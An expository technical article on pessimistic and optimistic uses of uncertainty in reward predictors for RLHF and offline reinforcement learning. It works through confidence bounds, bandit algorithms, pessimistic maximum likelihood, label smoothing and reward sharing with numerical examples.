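# Pessimistic and Optimistic Use of Uncertain Reward Predictors

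## Two ways to act on an uncertain reward prediction

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a system toward goals that nobody can write down as a formula, such as giving helpful answers. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) divides it into three steps. Developers first train a language model to follow users' requests. They then collect human judgements of responses and fit a second model to those judgements. Finally, they optimize the language model by sampling responses from it and rating them with the second model.

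The second model, a reward predictor, takes a prompt and a response and returns a numerical estimate of how good people would find that response. Papers on language models call it a reward model. The true reward is the quality underlying the labels. In simulations, researchers often use a larger "gold" reward model in its place, since they cannot ask people about every response.

People can label only a tiny share of what a language model might write, so the predictor is accurate on some responses and little better than a guess on others. Optimization makes this worse because a search for high scores finds overrated responses as well as good ones. Lambert calls the reward signal "at best a proxy objective" and warns of overoptimization, in which the predicted reward keeps rising while the true reward falls.

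If the developers have a measure of how unsure the predictor is about each response, the training algorithm can use it in two ways. A pessimistic algorithm subtracts it from the predicted reward, which steers the language model away from responses that few labels support. An optimistic algorithm adds it, which steers the model toward those responses and so collects the missing labels. An algorithm that uses the predicted reward unchanged is called greedy.

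### From comparisons to scores

A labeller can score a single response or choose the better of two. Language-model training mostly relies on choices between two responses, and turning them into a numerical reward requires an assumption about how people choose. The usual one is the Bradley-Terry model of 1952. As Li and Yan (2025), in *Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*, write it, the probability that a person prefers response $a_1$ to response $a_2$ for a prompt $x$ is

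$$P(a_1 \succ a_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,a_1) - r(x,a_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}},$$

where $r$ is the true reward. Equal rewards give a coin flip, a gap of 1 gives 73%, and a gap of 2 gives 88%. Developers fit the predictor by maximum likelihood: they look for the reward function under which the choices people actually made are as probable as possible.

Only differences between rewards enter the formula. Adding the same constant to the reward of every response to a prompt doesn't change the probabilities, so comparisons cannot determine the absolute level of a reward. Li and Yan resolve this ambiguity by measuring each reward relative to the average reward of a fixed "calibration" policy. (A policy is a rule that assigns probabilities to responses, such as a language model.) Because comparisons depend only on differences, the uncertainty in a predictor trained on them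 is also about differences in reward between responses, and it depends on which responses the labellers compared.

The model also helps to separate two kinds of uncertainty. If the true rewards of two responses differ by 0.2, people prefer the better one about 55% of the time. The other 45% of choices are label noise, which persists however many people answer. Uncertainty about the size of the gap is epistemic, and more labels reduce it, though slowly. Estimating this gap with a standard error of 0.1 takes about 400 comparisons of the same pair. Pessimism and optimism, as used here, concern only epistemic uncertainty.

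### What the language model optimizes

Developers rarely let the language model maximize the predicted reward outright. They start from a reference policy, normally the model as it stands after supervised fine-tuning on human-written answers, and charge a cost for moving away from it. For each prompt the objective is

$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}_{a \sim \pi}[r(x,a)] - \beta \, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}).$$

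The second term is the KL penalty. The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence is the average of $\log(\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ over the policy's own responses. It is zero when the policy matches the reference and grows as the two move apart. A larger coefficient $\beta$ keeps the policy closer to the reference. Some papers write $\eta$ for $1/\beta$.

This problem has an exact solution:

$$\pi^*(a \mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a \mid x)\, \exp(r(x,a)/\beta)}{Z(x)},$$

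where $Z(x)$ is the sum that makes the probabilities add up to one. To see why, substitute $r = \beta \log(\pi^*/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) + \beta \log Z$ into the objective. It becomes $\beta \log Z - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*)$. The policy has no influence on the first term, and the second is at its best, zero, exactly when $\pi = \pi^*$.

An error of size $e$ in the predicted reward multiplies a response's weight by $\exp(e/\beta)$. Because $\beta$ is usually small, even a small error can change the weight a lot. Li and Yan cite values around 0.01 and 0.02 for InstructGPT, OpenAI's instruction-following model of 2022. Adding a penalty or bonus to the reward changes the weight by the same exponential rule.

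### Lower and upper confidence bounds

In the simplest setting each response receives direct numerical scores, and the predictor's estimate is their average. If single labels scatter around the true reward with standard deviation $s$, the average of $n$ labels has standard error $s/\sqrt{n}$. The two adjusted rewards are then

$$\text{pessimistic} = \hat r(a) - k \cdot \frac{s}{\sqrt{n(a)}}, \qquad \text{optimistic} = \hat r(a) + k \cdot \frac{s}{\sqrt{n(a)}}.$$

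Statisticians call these the lower and upper confidence bounds. The confidence coefficient $k$ sets how pessimistic or optimistic the rule is. With $k = 2$ and roughly normal errors, the true reward lies between the two bounds about 95% of the time. Some methods instead subtract $\lambda$ times the variance.

Theorists usually take the width from an inequality that holds for any distribution of labels. For rewards between 0 and 1, Rashidinejad, Zhu and colleagues (2021) subtract $\sqrt{\log(2m/\delta)/(2n)}$ in *Bridging Offline Reinforcement Learning and Imitation Learning*, where $m$ is the number of options and $\delta$ the tolerated chance of error. With three options and $\delta = 0.05$, the penalty is $1.55/\sqrt{n}$, or about three standard errors if $s$ is 0.5. An option with no data gets an estimate of 0 and a penalty of 1.

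Counting labels does not carry over directly to language models, because almost every response is new. The uncertainty estimate must instead reflect how well the labelled data represent a response that nobody has labelled, a property called coverage. *Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?* (Jin, Yang and Wang, 2020) uses a width proportional to $\sqrt{\phi^\top \Lambda^{-1} \phi}$ for a predictor that is linear in a vector of features $\phi$. The matrix $\Lambda$ is the sum of $\phi\phi^\top$ over all the labelled examples, plus a small constant on the diagonal. The width is small when the data contain many examples with similar features and large when the features point in a direction that is poorly represented in the data. If each response has its own separate feature and the constant is 1, the expression becomes $1/\sqrt{n+1}$, where $n is the number of labels for that response,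 which is nearly the label-count rule.

Large neural networks have no such ready-made formula. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* that an ordinary reward model trained with the Bradley-Terry likelihood returns a score but no estimate of its uncertainty. They list two practical ways to get one. An ensemble trains several reward predictors and uses their disagreement on a response as the estimate, while a Bayesian last layer replaces the final weights with a probability distribution over weights. They stress that with either method, the adjustment is useful only if the estimate tracks true epistemic uncertainty. Ordinary training can prevent this, because a yes-or-no label records a preference held with 51% confidence the same way as one held with 99% confidence.

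### Three responses, three rules

Suppose labellers directly score three candidate responses to one prompt, with noise that has a standard deviation of 0.5. Response A has 100 labels, B has 4, and C has one, which happened to be high.

| Response | Labels | Estimate | True reward | Standard error | Lower bound (k = 2) | Upper bound (k = 2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.70 |
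| B | 4 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.25 | 0.30 | 1.30 |
| C | 1 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.50 | -0.10 | 1.90 |

The greedy rule selects C, which has the highest estimate, and obtains a true reward of 0.1. The pessimistic rule compares lower bounds, selects A and obtains 0.6. The optimistic rule compares upper bounds and also selects C. None of the three selects B, the best response, though the pessimistic rule would have done so with a smaller $k$.

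Greedy and optimistic selection both choose C here, but for different reasons. The greedy rule chooses C because a lucky label gave it the highest estimate. The optimistic rule would choose C even if the label had been mediocre. If C's estimate were 0.4, its upper bound would be 1.40, still above B's 1.30, while the greedy rule would switch to B.

C's high estimate is not very unusual either. It is 1.6 standard errors too high, which happens to a given response about one time in 18. But a language model has many responses to choose from. Among 20 responses that are all as poor as C and have one label each, the chance that at least one receives an estimate of 0.9 or more is about two in three, and a rule that picks the highest estimate will select that response.

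The same figures can be used with a KL penalty, under which the policy spreads its probability across the responses instead of choosing one. Suppose the reference policy gives each response a probability of one third and $\beta = 0.1$. The reference policy then has an average true reward of 0.50 and an average predicted reward of 0.77. Optimizing the unadjusted estimates puts 71% of the probability on C. This is an example of overoptimization, since the predicted reward rises to 0.86 while the true reward falls to 0.30. Optimizing the lower bounds puts 88% on A and 12% on B, for a true reward of 0.62. Optimizing the upper bounds puts nearly all the probability on C, for a true reward of 0.10.

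On these numbers alone optimism looks like a mistake. It is, if the choice is final.

### Whether more labels will come

Li and Yan distinguish offline from online RLHF. In offline RLHF, people label one fixed collection of responses, and the predictor never changes afterwards. In online RLHF, the current policy generates new responses, people label them, and the predictor and the policy then learn from them. Each such cycle is a labelling round. How useful optimism is depends almost entirely on whether RLHF is offline or online.

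A short argument shows why. Write $b(a)$ for the amount subtracted or added, and suppose that every estimate is within $b(a)$ of the truth, as it is in the example. Let $a^*$ be the best response and $\hat a$ the one with the highest lower bound. Then

$$r(\hat a) \;\ge\; \hat r(\hat a) - b(\hat a) \;\ge\; \hat r(a^*) - b(a^*) \;\ge\; r(a^*) - 2b(a^*).$$

The pessimistic rule therefore loses at most twice the uncertainty of the *best* response. Jin and colleagues prove the same bound for decisions that unfold over many steps. The bound doesn't depend on the uncertainty of bad responses, so a thousand poor responses with one label each don't weaken it. The same argument works with any other response in place of the best one. A's uncertainty term is 0.1, so the rule could not have done worse than 0.6 minus 0.2, or 0.4, whatever the data on B and C looked like.

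Now let $\tilde a$ be the response with the highest upper bound. The inequalities run the other way:

$$r(a^*) \;\le\; \hat r(a^*) + b(a^*) \;\le\; \hat r(\tilde a) + b(\tilde a) \;\le\; r(\tilde a) + 2b(\tilde a).$$

The optimistic rule loses at most twice the uncertainty of the response it *selected*. Without further labels this guarantee is weak, because the rule favours uncertain responses and a policy that settles on C stays with it. If people keep labelling the responses the policy selects, choosing an overestimated response produces the labels that correct its estimate, and the guarantee improves. New labels for C will average 0.1, which lowers its estimated reward, and its uncertainty bonus shrinks as the labels accumulate.

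Pessimism has the opposite weakness. Its loss depends on the uncertainty about the best response, and selecting a different response does not reduce that uncertainty. In the example, the pessimistic rule passes over B because B has only four labels. If only the selected response gets new labels, they all go to A and confirm that A is worth 0.6, while B's value stays uncertain and the rule keeps passing over it. The loss is small, 0.2 per use, but it continues indefinitely, whereas the optimistic rule loses 0.7 per use for a limited time.

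### Where the two rules come from

Optimism is the older idea and comes from the multi-armed bandit problem. A player faces several slot machines with unknown average payouts and must decide after each play which to try next. Lai and Robbins (1985), in *Asymptotically Efficient Adaptive Allocation Rules*, thought clinical trials "a more worthy setting", where the machines are treatments of unknown efficacy and there is a long sequence of patients to treat. The measure of success is regret, the total reward lost compared with always using the best option.

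Their rule identifies a leader, the option with the highest average among those with a reasonable share of the trials. Before sampling the leader again, it checks the other options in turn. If an apparently inferior option's upper confidence bound still reaches the leader's average, that option has had too few trials to be ruled out, so the rule samples it instead.

Lai and Robbins also proved that some such checking is unavoidable. Any rule that performs well on every version of the problem must try each inferior option about $(\log n)/I$ times in $n$ trials, where $I$ measures how easily data distinguish the option from the best one. For normal noise, $I$ is the squared gap divided by twice the noise variance. With the example's numbers and 1,000 trials, the formula gives about 7 trials for C, which is far below B, and about 86 for A, which is close to B. These figures are rough because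 the result is exact only as $n$ grows without limit, but they show that near misses need far more labels than bad responses.

The rule that most people now associate with optimism is simpler. Auer, Cesa-Bianchi and Fischer (2002), in *Finite-time Analysis of the Multiarmed Bandit Problem*, analysed a policy called UCB1, which always plays the option with the highest value of

$$\text{average reward} + \sqrt{\frac{2 \ln n}{n_j}},$$

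where $n_j$ counts the plays of option $j$ and $n$ counts all plays. The bonus of a neglected option creeps upward as $n$ grows, so the policy never abandons an option entirely. For rewards between 0 and 1 they proved that regret grows only logarithmically, at every finite number of plays and not just in the limit. Their proof uses the optimistic inequality above: once an option has had about $8 \ln n / \Delta^2$ plays, where $\Delta$ is its gap to the best, its bonus is too small for the policy to select it again unless one of the confidence bounds fails. Exploring at random with a constant probability does much worse, because the player goes on paying for random trials forever and regret grows in proportion to $n$.

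The theory of pessimism developed around 2020 in offline reinforcement learning, where an algorithm learns from a fixed dataset, such as health records or logs of human driving, and cannot try anything new. Jin and colleagues describe their penalty as the exploration bonus with its sign flipped. They attribute the failure of greedy learning to what they call spurious correlation. Each estimate may be right on average, but the algorithm chooses using the same data that produced the errors, so it tends to pick an option whose value is overestimated.

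Rashidinejad and colleagues give a case very close to response C. The best option always gives a reward of 1/2 and supplies most of the data. The others give 1 with probability 1/4 and 0 otherwise, and the dataset contains very few trials of them. If one of them has a single trial, with a reward of 1, its average is 1 and the greedy rule selects it. They prove that this kind of failure can persist in large datasets, even when the best option supplies more than 90% of the data. For any dataset size from 500 upward, there is such a problem on which the greedy rule loses close to 0.3 on average. The pessimistic rule's loss shrinks toward zero as the dataset grows, roughly as one over the square root of its size.

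They also caution against treating the two rules as mirror images. UCB1 and its relatives achieve the best possible growth of regret in the bandit problem, but the lower-bound rule is not optimal in a comparable sense in the offline version with a single context (a single prompt, in a language model's case). When the best option supplies more than half of the data, choosing the most frequent option makes errors that become exponentially rare as data accumulate. No single way of setting the penalty matches this while also doing as well as possible on less favourable datasets. A very large penalty makes the lower-bound rule choose the most frequent option too. In the example, a heavy penalty selects A because A has 100 of the 105 labels, although B is better. Rashidinejad and colleagues prove that with two or more contexts, the lower-bound rule comes within logarithmic factors of the best achievable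 performance, however large or small a share of the data the best choices supply.

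## Pessimistic maximum likelihood from a fixed set of comparisons

The lower-confidence-bound rule above relied on labellers scoring each response directly. Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, analysed pessimism for a fixed batch of comparisons instead. They proved that a reward predictor can fit the comparisons well and still produce a bad policy when used greedily. Subtracting an uncertainty term from the predicted reward prevents this, provided the comparisons cover a good policy.

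### A linear reward fitted to comparisons

They assume that the true reward is linear in $d$ known features of the prompt $x$ and response $a$:

$$r_\theta(x,a) = \theta^\top \phi(x,a).$$

In a language model, the features $\phi$ would be the output of the pretrained network with its last layer removed, so only the weights $\theta$ have to be learned from the comparisons. The theory also assumes that every feature vector has length at most $L$ and that the true weights $\theta^*$ have length at most $B$, so every true reward lies between $-LB$ and $LB$.

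For comparison $i$, let $z_i$ be the features of the first response minus those of the second. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a labeller prefers the first response with probability $\sigma(\theta^\top z_i)$. The maximum-likelihood estimate $\hat\theta$ minimizes

$$-\sum_{i=1}^n \Big[\, y_i \log \sigma(\theta^\top z_i) + (1-y_i)\log \sigma(-\theta^\top z_i) \Big],$$

where $y_i$ is 1 if the labeller preferred the first response and 0 otherwise. This is ordinary logistic regression on feature differences.

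### The confidence ellipsoid

The estimate is more reliable in some directions than in others, depending on how the compared responses differed. The matrix $\Sigma = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i z_i z_i^\top$ summarizes those differences. With probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$\sqrt{(\hat\theta-\theta^*)^\top(\Sigma+\lambda I)(\hat\theta-\theta^*)} \;\le\; f, \qquad f = C\sqrt{\frac{d+\log(1/\delta)}{\gamma^2 n} + \lambda B^2}.$$

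Here $C$ is an unspecified constant, and $\lambda$ is a small positive number that keeps the matrix invertible. Apart from the $\lambda$ term, the left side is the root-mean-square error in the predicted reward gap over the pairs that people compared. The weights that satisfy the inequality form an ellipsoid centred on $\hat\theta$, which is longer in directions where the compared responses differed less often.

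If $\lambda$ is negligible, quadrupling the number of comparisons halves $f$, and doubling the number of features requires about twice as many comparisons to keep $f$ the same. The failure probability $\delta$ has little effect on $f$ in high dimensions. With 1,000 features, lowering $\delta$ from 5% to 0.1% raises $d+\log(1/\delta)$ from about 1,003 to 1,007.

The factor $\gamma$ measures how informative the least informative comparison could be. A vote gives the most information about the reward gap between two responses when they are evenly matched, and little when it nearly always goes the same way. For a gap $g$, this information is measured by $1/(2+e^{g}+e^{-g})$, which is 0.25 at $g=0$ and 0.007 at $g=5$, and $\gamma$ is its value at the largest possible gap, $2LB$. (The published lemma has $LB$ in the exponent, but its proof uses $2LB$.) Since $f$ grows with $1/\gamma$, a wide range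 of possible rewards makes the ellipsoid very large. *Eliciting Truthful Feedback for Preference-Based Learning via the VCG Mechanism* (2025) uses a newer bound that grows only with $\sqrt{1/\gamma}$ but has an extra factor that is logarithmic in the number of comparisons. At a largest gap of 5, the newer bound replaces a factor of 150 with a factor of 12, before counting the logarithmic factor.

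The same construction works when labellers rank several responses at once. InstructGPT's developers split each ranking into pairs and fitted those, and Zhu and colleagues show that this also gives a valid ellipsoid. Fitting the probability of the complete ranking is more efficient when data are plentiful. In their simulations, it had a smaller error than fitting pairs for rankings of both four and nine items, and the difference was larger with nine.

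### From the worst case to a penalty

The pessimistic algorithm scores each policy under the least favourable weights in the ellipsoid and returns the policy with the highest score. Let $u$ be the average feature vector of the policy's responses over prompts, minus a fixed baseline vector $v$. The policy's value relative to the baseline is then $\theta^\top u$.

To find its minimum, write $M = \Sigma + \lambda I$ and $\theta = \hat\theta + \Delta$, and let $w = M^{1/2}\Delta$. The weights lie in the ellipsoid exactly when $w$ has length at most $f$. In these terms

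$$\theta^\top u = \hat\theta^\top u + w^\top M^{-1/2}u.$$

The first term is fixed. The second is smallest when $w$ has its full length $f$ and points in the direction opposite to $M^{-1/2}u$, where it equals $-f$ times the length of that vector. The pessimistic value of a policy $\pi$ is therefore

$$\hat J(\pi) = \hat\theta^\top u - f\sqrt{u^\top M^{-1} u}.$$

This formula ignores the length limit on the weights; including it could only make the worst case milder. The formula is a lower confidence bound in which $f$ acts as the confidence coefficient and the square root acts as the standard error. The theorem shows how $f$ should change with the data, but it doesn't give a value for $f$ because $C$ is unknown, so practitioners have to tune it. The square root has the form that Jin and colleagues used for directly observed rewards, except that $M$ contains feature differences and $u$ describes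 the policy's average behaviour.

### Why a baseline is necessary

Comparisons determine only differences between rewards, so a feature that all responses share cancels out of every $z_i$. The data give no information about its weight, and the ellipsoid is very long in that direction.

Zhu and colleagues illustrate the problem with two responses to one prompt, whose features are $(1,1)$ and $(1,0)$. Every comparison between them has the feature difference $(0,1)$, so no number of comparisons reveals anything about the first weight. With $\lambda = 0.01$ and no baseline, the square root in the penalty is 10.05 for the first response and 10.00 for the second. These values are so large that the guarantee is worthless, and so close that the penalty hardly affects the choice. If the baseline $v$ is the second response's feature vector, the values become 0.995 and 0, because subtracting $v$ removes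 the shared feature and leaves only the uncertainty about the difference in reward between the two responses.

As a rule of thumb, they suggest using the most common feature vector in the data as the baseline.

### An accurate fit with a bad policy

Their counterexample has four responses to one prompt and three features. The third feature is zero for every response, so only the first two matter. Their values are $(1,1)$, $(1,0)$, $(0,0)$ and $(0,1)$ for responses 1 to 4. The true weights of these two features are $-1$ and $0.1$, so response 4 is the best. Of the $n$ comparisons, $n-1$ are between responses 1 and 2, and one is between responses 2 and 3.

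The many comparisons give an accurate estimate of the second weight, but the estimate of the first depends on one vote. Although response 3 is better than response 2 by one point, that vote goes to response 2 about 27% of the time. When it does, maximum likelihood makes the first weight as large as the length limit allows, which is about 1.36 with the limit of 2 that they use. The table shows the result for 10,000 comparisons, assuming that the second weight is estimated exactly. The penalties use $f = 4/\sqrt n$, about two standard errors for a gap between evenly matched responses, with a baseline of zero and a negligible $\lambda$.

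| Response | True reward | Estimate after the misleading vote | Penalty | Lower bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | -0.9 | 1.46 | 4.00 | -2.54 |
| 2 | -1.0 | 1.36 | 4.00 | -2.64 |
| 3 | 0.0 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 4 | 0.1 | 0.10 | 0.04 | 0.06 |

The greedy rule selects response 1 and loses one point, even though the fit to the data is excellent. The predicted gap is wrong by 2.36 on one comparison in 10,000, which gives a root-mean-square error of 0.024. Adding comparisons between responses 1 and 2 reduces this error further but doesn't correct the mistake, and the greedy rule still loses about 0.27 in expectation. The published proof shows a loss of at least 0.1.

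The pessimistic rule selects response 4, even though it appears in none of the comparisons. Responses 1 and 2 differ in the same feature that separates response 4 from response 3, so comparisons between them show that response 4 is slightly better than response 3. With only 500 comparisons, the penalty on response 4 would be 0.18, and the rule would select response 3 instead, losing 0.1 in reward.

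Simulations of this problem, with 10 to 500 comparisons and 100 repetitions at each size, agreed with the theory. As the number of comparisons grew, the error of the fit and the loss of the pessimistic policy both fell, but the greedy policy stayed bad. *Dual Active Learning for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024) also justifies a pessimistic final policy on the grounds that an accurate fit does not guarantee a good greedy policy.

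### What the comparisons have to cover

The guarantee follows from the argument given earlier for individual responses, with policies in their place. If the true weights lie in the ellipsoid, the pessimistic policy $\hat\pi$ satisfies

$$J(\pi^*) - J(\hat\pi) \;\le\; 2f\sqrt{u_*^\top M^{-1}u_*},$$

where $J$ is a policy's true average reward and $u_*$ is the average feature vector of the best policy $\pi^*$, minus the baseline. As before, only the uncertainty about $\pi^*$ matters, and any other policy can take its place.

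The bound is useful only if the comparisons determine the value of that one policy well, a condition called single-policy coverage, or single-policy concentrability. With direct scores and a single prompt, this condition reduces to one coefficient. In the setup in *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the optimal policy always chooses the best option, so the coefficient is one divided by that option's share of the data. Response B in the earlier three-response example had 4 of the 105 labels, so its coefficient would be about 26. Older theory required good coverage of every policy. *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) describes how later work steadily relaxed that requirement, and it describes the optimal amount of data as settled for model-based offline learning from rewards.

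Zhu and colleagues also show that no algorithm can have a much better worst-case guarantee than pessimism. If the square root in the bound is at most $\Lambda$ for the best policy, every algorithm has a loss of at least a constant times $\Lambda\sqrt{d/n}$ on some such problem. The pessimistic bound depends on coverage, dimension and number of comparisons in the same way.

For comparisons, though, covering a good policy means covering its difference from the baseline, so the counterexample depends on which baseline is used. A baseline of zero equals the feature vector of response 3, whereas the rule of thumb would choose response 2, which takes part in every comparison. Relative to response 2, the penalty is 0.04 for response 1 and 4.00 for responses 3 and 4. The pessimistic rule then selects response 1 whichever way the lone vote goes and loses a full point every time, which is worse than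 greedy selection. This is consistent with the theorem, because the bound never shrinks with that baseline. The data establish that response 1 is better than response 2 and response 4 better than response 3, but they give almost no information about which pair is better, so the baseline determines which pair the algorithm treats as safe.

Zhan, Uehara and colleagues (2023), in *Provable Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, account for this dependence by defining coverage in terms of both a target policy and a reference distribution. They also don't assume that the reward is linear. Their confidence set contains every reward function in the developer's chosen class whose log-likelihood on the comparisons is within a fixed margin of the maximum. For each policy, the algorithm finds the reward function in the set that minimizes the policy's average reward minus that of the reference,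 and it returns the policy with the highest minimum. They recommend using the distribution that produced one of the two items in each comparison as the reference.

This generality makes the algorithm harder to compute. Zhan and colleagues acknowledge that finding the best worst case is hard in general and suggest replacing the constraint on reward functions with a penalty term. *Direct Preference Optimization with Rating Information* (2026) calls the algorithm "not implementable" because it requires confidence sets for the reward and, in conversations with several turns, for how the conversation develops. Some of this may be unnecessary under a KL penalty. In that setting, *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* (2025) proves that unadjusted estimates suffice offline with single-policy coverage.

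### Unbounded rewards and neural networks

The misleading vote in the counterexample raised the estimate only to 1.36 because the theory limits the length of the weights. Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2024), in *Iterative Data Smoothing*, consider an example without such a limit, in which three responses P, Q and R have true rewards 1, 0 and 0. People compare P with Q 1,000 times and P with R once. R wins its only comparison with probability 0.27. If it wins, the likelihood of that vote increases with R's estimated reward and has no maximum, so the fitted estimate is infinite and remains infinite after subtracting any finite penalty.

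They therefore state that pessimistic maximum likelihood works only if the best response keeps a minimum share of the comparisons and all estimated rewards stay within a fixed bound. A neural network's outputs may be unbounded. Its confidence intervals are also difficult and computationally intensive to calculate, because the ellipsoid requires fixed features, while training a network changes its features along with its weights. Their 2023 paper includes a version for nonlinear rewards, but the curvature of the reward function adds a term to the error bound that remains no matter how many comparisons people make. For neural networks, they pointed to heuristic substitutes, including the KL penalty.

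### Softening the labels during training

Their 2024 alternative leaves the predictor's output alone and changes its training labels. Training begins with the usual labels of 0 and 1. After each pass through the data (an epoch), the algorithm moves every label part of the way toward the predictor's current opinion:

$$y_{\text{new}} = (1-\rho)\,y_{\text{old}} + \rho\,\sigma\big(\hat r(a)-\hat r(a')\big).$$

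The predictor is trained to match the labels while the labels move toward its predictions at a rate set by the step size $\rho$. When a pair has many comparisons, the predictor learns the true gap before the labels change much, whereas the label for a pair with only one comparison moves toward the predictor's existing prediction before it has much effect on training.

Each comparison among P, Q and R moves the estimates of the two compared responses by equal amounts in opposite directions. All three estimates start at zero. P's rises to about 0.5 and Q's falls to about -0.5, which gives the correct gap of 1. R's single vote stops having much effect early on, so R's estimate stays near zero and P's remains the highest. Unlike a lower confidence bound, this procedure does not lower R's estimate for being uncertain.

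A related calculation helps explain why developers often train reward models for only one epoch. If all estimates start equal, a single gradient step sets each one in proportion to the response's wins minus its losses. P would have about 731 wins and 269 losses, a difference of about 460, while R's difference could not exceed 1.

The paper tests the method on simulated problems with 60 comparisons among 10 or 20 responses. Ordinary and pessimistic maximum likelihood both overfitted and overoptimized, whereas label softening reached the highest reward. The paper attributes the failure of pessimism to the unbounded estimates. The experiments used only one random seed.

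They also trained reward models with 125 million, 1 billion and 3 billion parameters on a public dataset of helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons. A 6-billion-parameter reward model supplied the labels and served as the "gold" reward, a stand-in for the true one. Ordinary training began to overfit after one or two epochs, while the loss under label softening kept falling. When they optimized a 125-million-parameter language model against the resulting predictors, the gold reward declined within a few thousand steps under the ordinary predictor but kept rising under the softened one. The experiment did not include a pessimistic method, so it cannot show whether softened labels work better than an explicit uncertainty penalty on language models.

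The method also has less theoretical support than the ellipsoid. If training continues until nothing changes, all responses end up with the same reward, so the benefit depends on stopping in time. In the experiments, the checkpoint with the lowest validation loss was restored after every epoch. A variant for which the true rewards are a stable end point performed worse. The two-speed argument requires the labels of well-covered pairs to change very little throughout training, but in the language-model experiments $\rho$ was 0.7, which leaves less than 3% of the original label after three updates.

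## Scoring unlabelled episodes with a pessimistic reward

Pessimistic maximum likelihood learns only from data that people have labelled, but developers often have far more unlabelled data. A robot may have logged thousands of episodes (complete runs of a task), of which someone rated fifty. Each step records the robot's state, its action and the state that followed, and a labelled step also has a numerical reward. The unlabelled steps still show what each action leads to, which an offline algorithm needs for planning, but the algorithm cannot train on them until something fills in the missing rewards.

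A reward predictor trained on the labelled steps can supply rewards for the rest, but the policy then learns to favour whatever the predictor overrates. In *The Provable Benefits of Unsupervised Data Sharing for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Hu, Yang and colleagues (2023) instead give the unlabelled steps a lower confidence bound on the reward. They call this method Provable Data Sharing (PDS).

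### A penalty for rewards and a penalty for transitions

The theory assumes that rewards and the probabilities of the next state are both linear in known features $\phi(s,a)$ of the state and action. A regression on the labelled steps gives reward weights $\hat\theta$, and each step then receives the reward

$$\tilde r(s,a) = \max\Big\{\phi(s,a)^\top\hat\theta - \alpha\sqrt{\phi(s,a)^\top\Lambda^{-1}\phi(s,a)},\; 0\Big\}.$$

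The square root is the width that Jin and colleagues used, with the matrix $\Lambda$ computed from the labelled steps alone, and $\alpha$ is the confidence coefficient. True rewards are never negative in this setting, so raising negative values to zero keeps the result a valid lower bound. (The formal theorem covers a variant that searches the confidence set for the reward function with the lowest achievable value. The formula is an easier substitute.)

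The last step is to run an offline algorithm on the labelled and unlabelled data together. Hu and colleagues use Jin and colleagues' pessimistic value iteration, which subtracts a second penalty from each action's estimated long-term value. This penalty has the same form as the first, but its matrix sums over all the steps in the combined data. Unlabelled episodes therefore reduce the penalty for uncertain transitions but not the penalty for uncertain rewards.

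For neural networks, Hu and colleagues train ten reward predictors and start from the lowest prediction, which is about 1.5 standard deviations below the mean if the errors are normally distributed. They then subtract a further $k$ standard deviations. They set $k$ to 25 times the fraction by which the average predicted reward of the unlabelled data falls short of that of the labelled data. A shortfall of 10% gives $k = 2.5$, and with no shortfall $k$ is zero. These experiments use implicit Q-learning (IQL) as the offline algorithm.

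### Few labels and limited coverage

Leaving out constants and logarithms, the theorem bounds the loss relative to the best policy by

$$\frac{r_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}\sqrt{\frac{d^3}{N_0C_0+N_1C_1}} \;+\; \frac{r_{\max}}{1-\gamma}\sqrt{\frac{d^2}{N_0C_0}}.$$

There are $N_0$ labelled and $N_1$ unlabelled steps, $d$ features and a maximum reward of $r_{\max}$. The discount factor $\gamma$ sets how much later rewards count, and $1/(1-\gamma)$ is roughly the number of steps that matter. The coefficients $C_0$ and $C_1$ measure how well each dataset covers the states and actions of the best policy. Higher values mean better coverage, which is the opposite of the convention in the previous section.

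The first term is the error from limited coverage of states and actions, and both datasets reduce it. Suppose 50,000 labelled steps have a coverage coefficient of 0.5 and 600,000 unlabelled steps have a coefficient of 0.1. Adding the unlabelled steps raises $N_0C_0+N_1C_1$ from 25,000 to 85,000 and cuts the first term by 46%. The second term is the error from having few reward labels, and unlabelled data does not change it. With unlimited unlabelled data of positive coverage, only the second term remains, and the bound is the same as for a one-step problem with rewards between 0 and $r_{\max}/(1-\gamma)$.

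Coverage error dominates when the horizon is long. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and 100 features, the label term is at most 0.2% of the coverage term from labelled data alone, ignoring logarithms. This compares worst-case bounds, and the gap is partly due to the choice of offline algorithm. Hu and colleagues note that with some model-based algorithms the ratio would not depend on the number of features. A longer horizon would still favour sharing.

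### Giving every unlabelled step the minimum reward

A year earlier, *How to Leverage Unlabeled Data in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Yu, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) had introduced a much cruder method, unlabeled data sharing (UDS), which trains no reward predictor. UDS gives every unlabelled step the lowest possible reward, which is set to zero, and runs a conservative offline algorithm on the labelled and unlabelled data together. PDS would have the same effect with an infinite $k$, and with $k=0$ and the mean prediction it would be ordinary reward prediction.

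UDS can work because it sometimes only rescales the rewards. Let $f(s,a)$ be the labelled share of the steps with a given state and action. Averaging true rewards with zeros gives an effective reward of about $f(s,a)\,r(s,a)$. If someone labelled a random tenth of the data, every reward shrinks to about a tenth and the best policy stays the best. Hu and colleagues correctly object that the average reward error under UDS never vanishes while the ratio of labelled to unlabelled data stays fixed, but the same is true of uniform shrinkage, which does no harm.

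The bias appears when $f$ varies. Suppose action A has a true reward of 0.6 and half of its steps have labels, while action B has a true reward of 0.9 and a tenth of its steps have labels. Their effective rewards are 0.30 and 0.09, so the algorithm ranks A above B.

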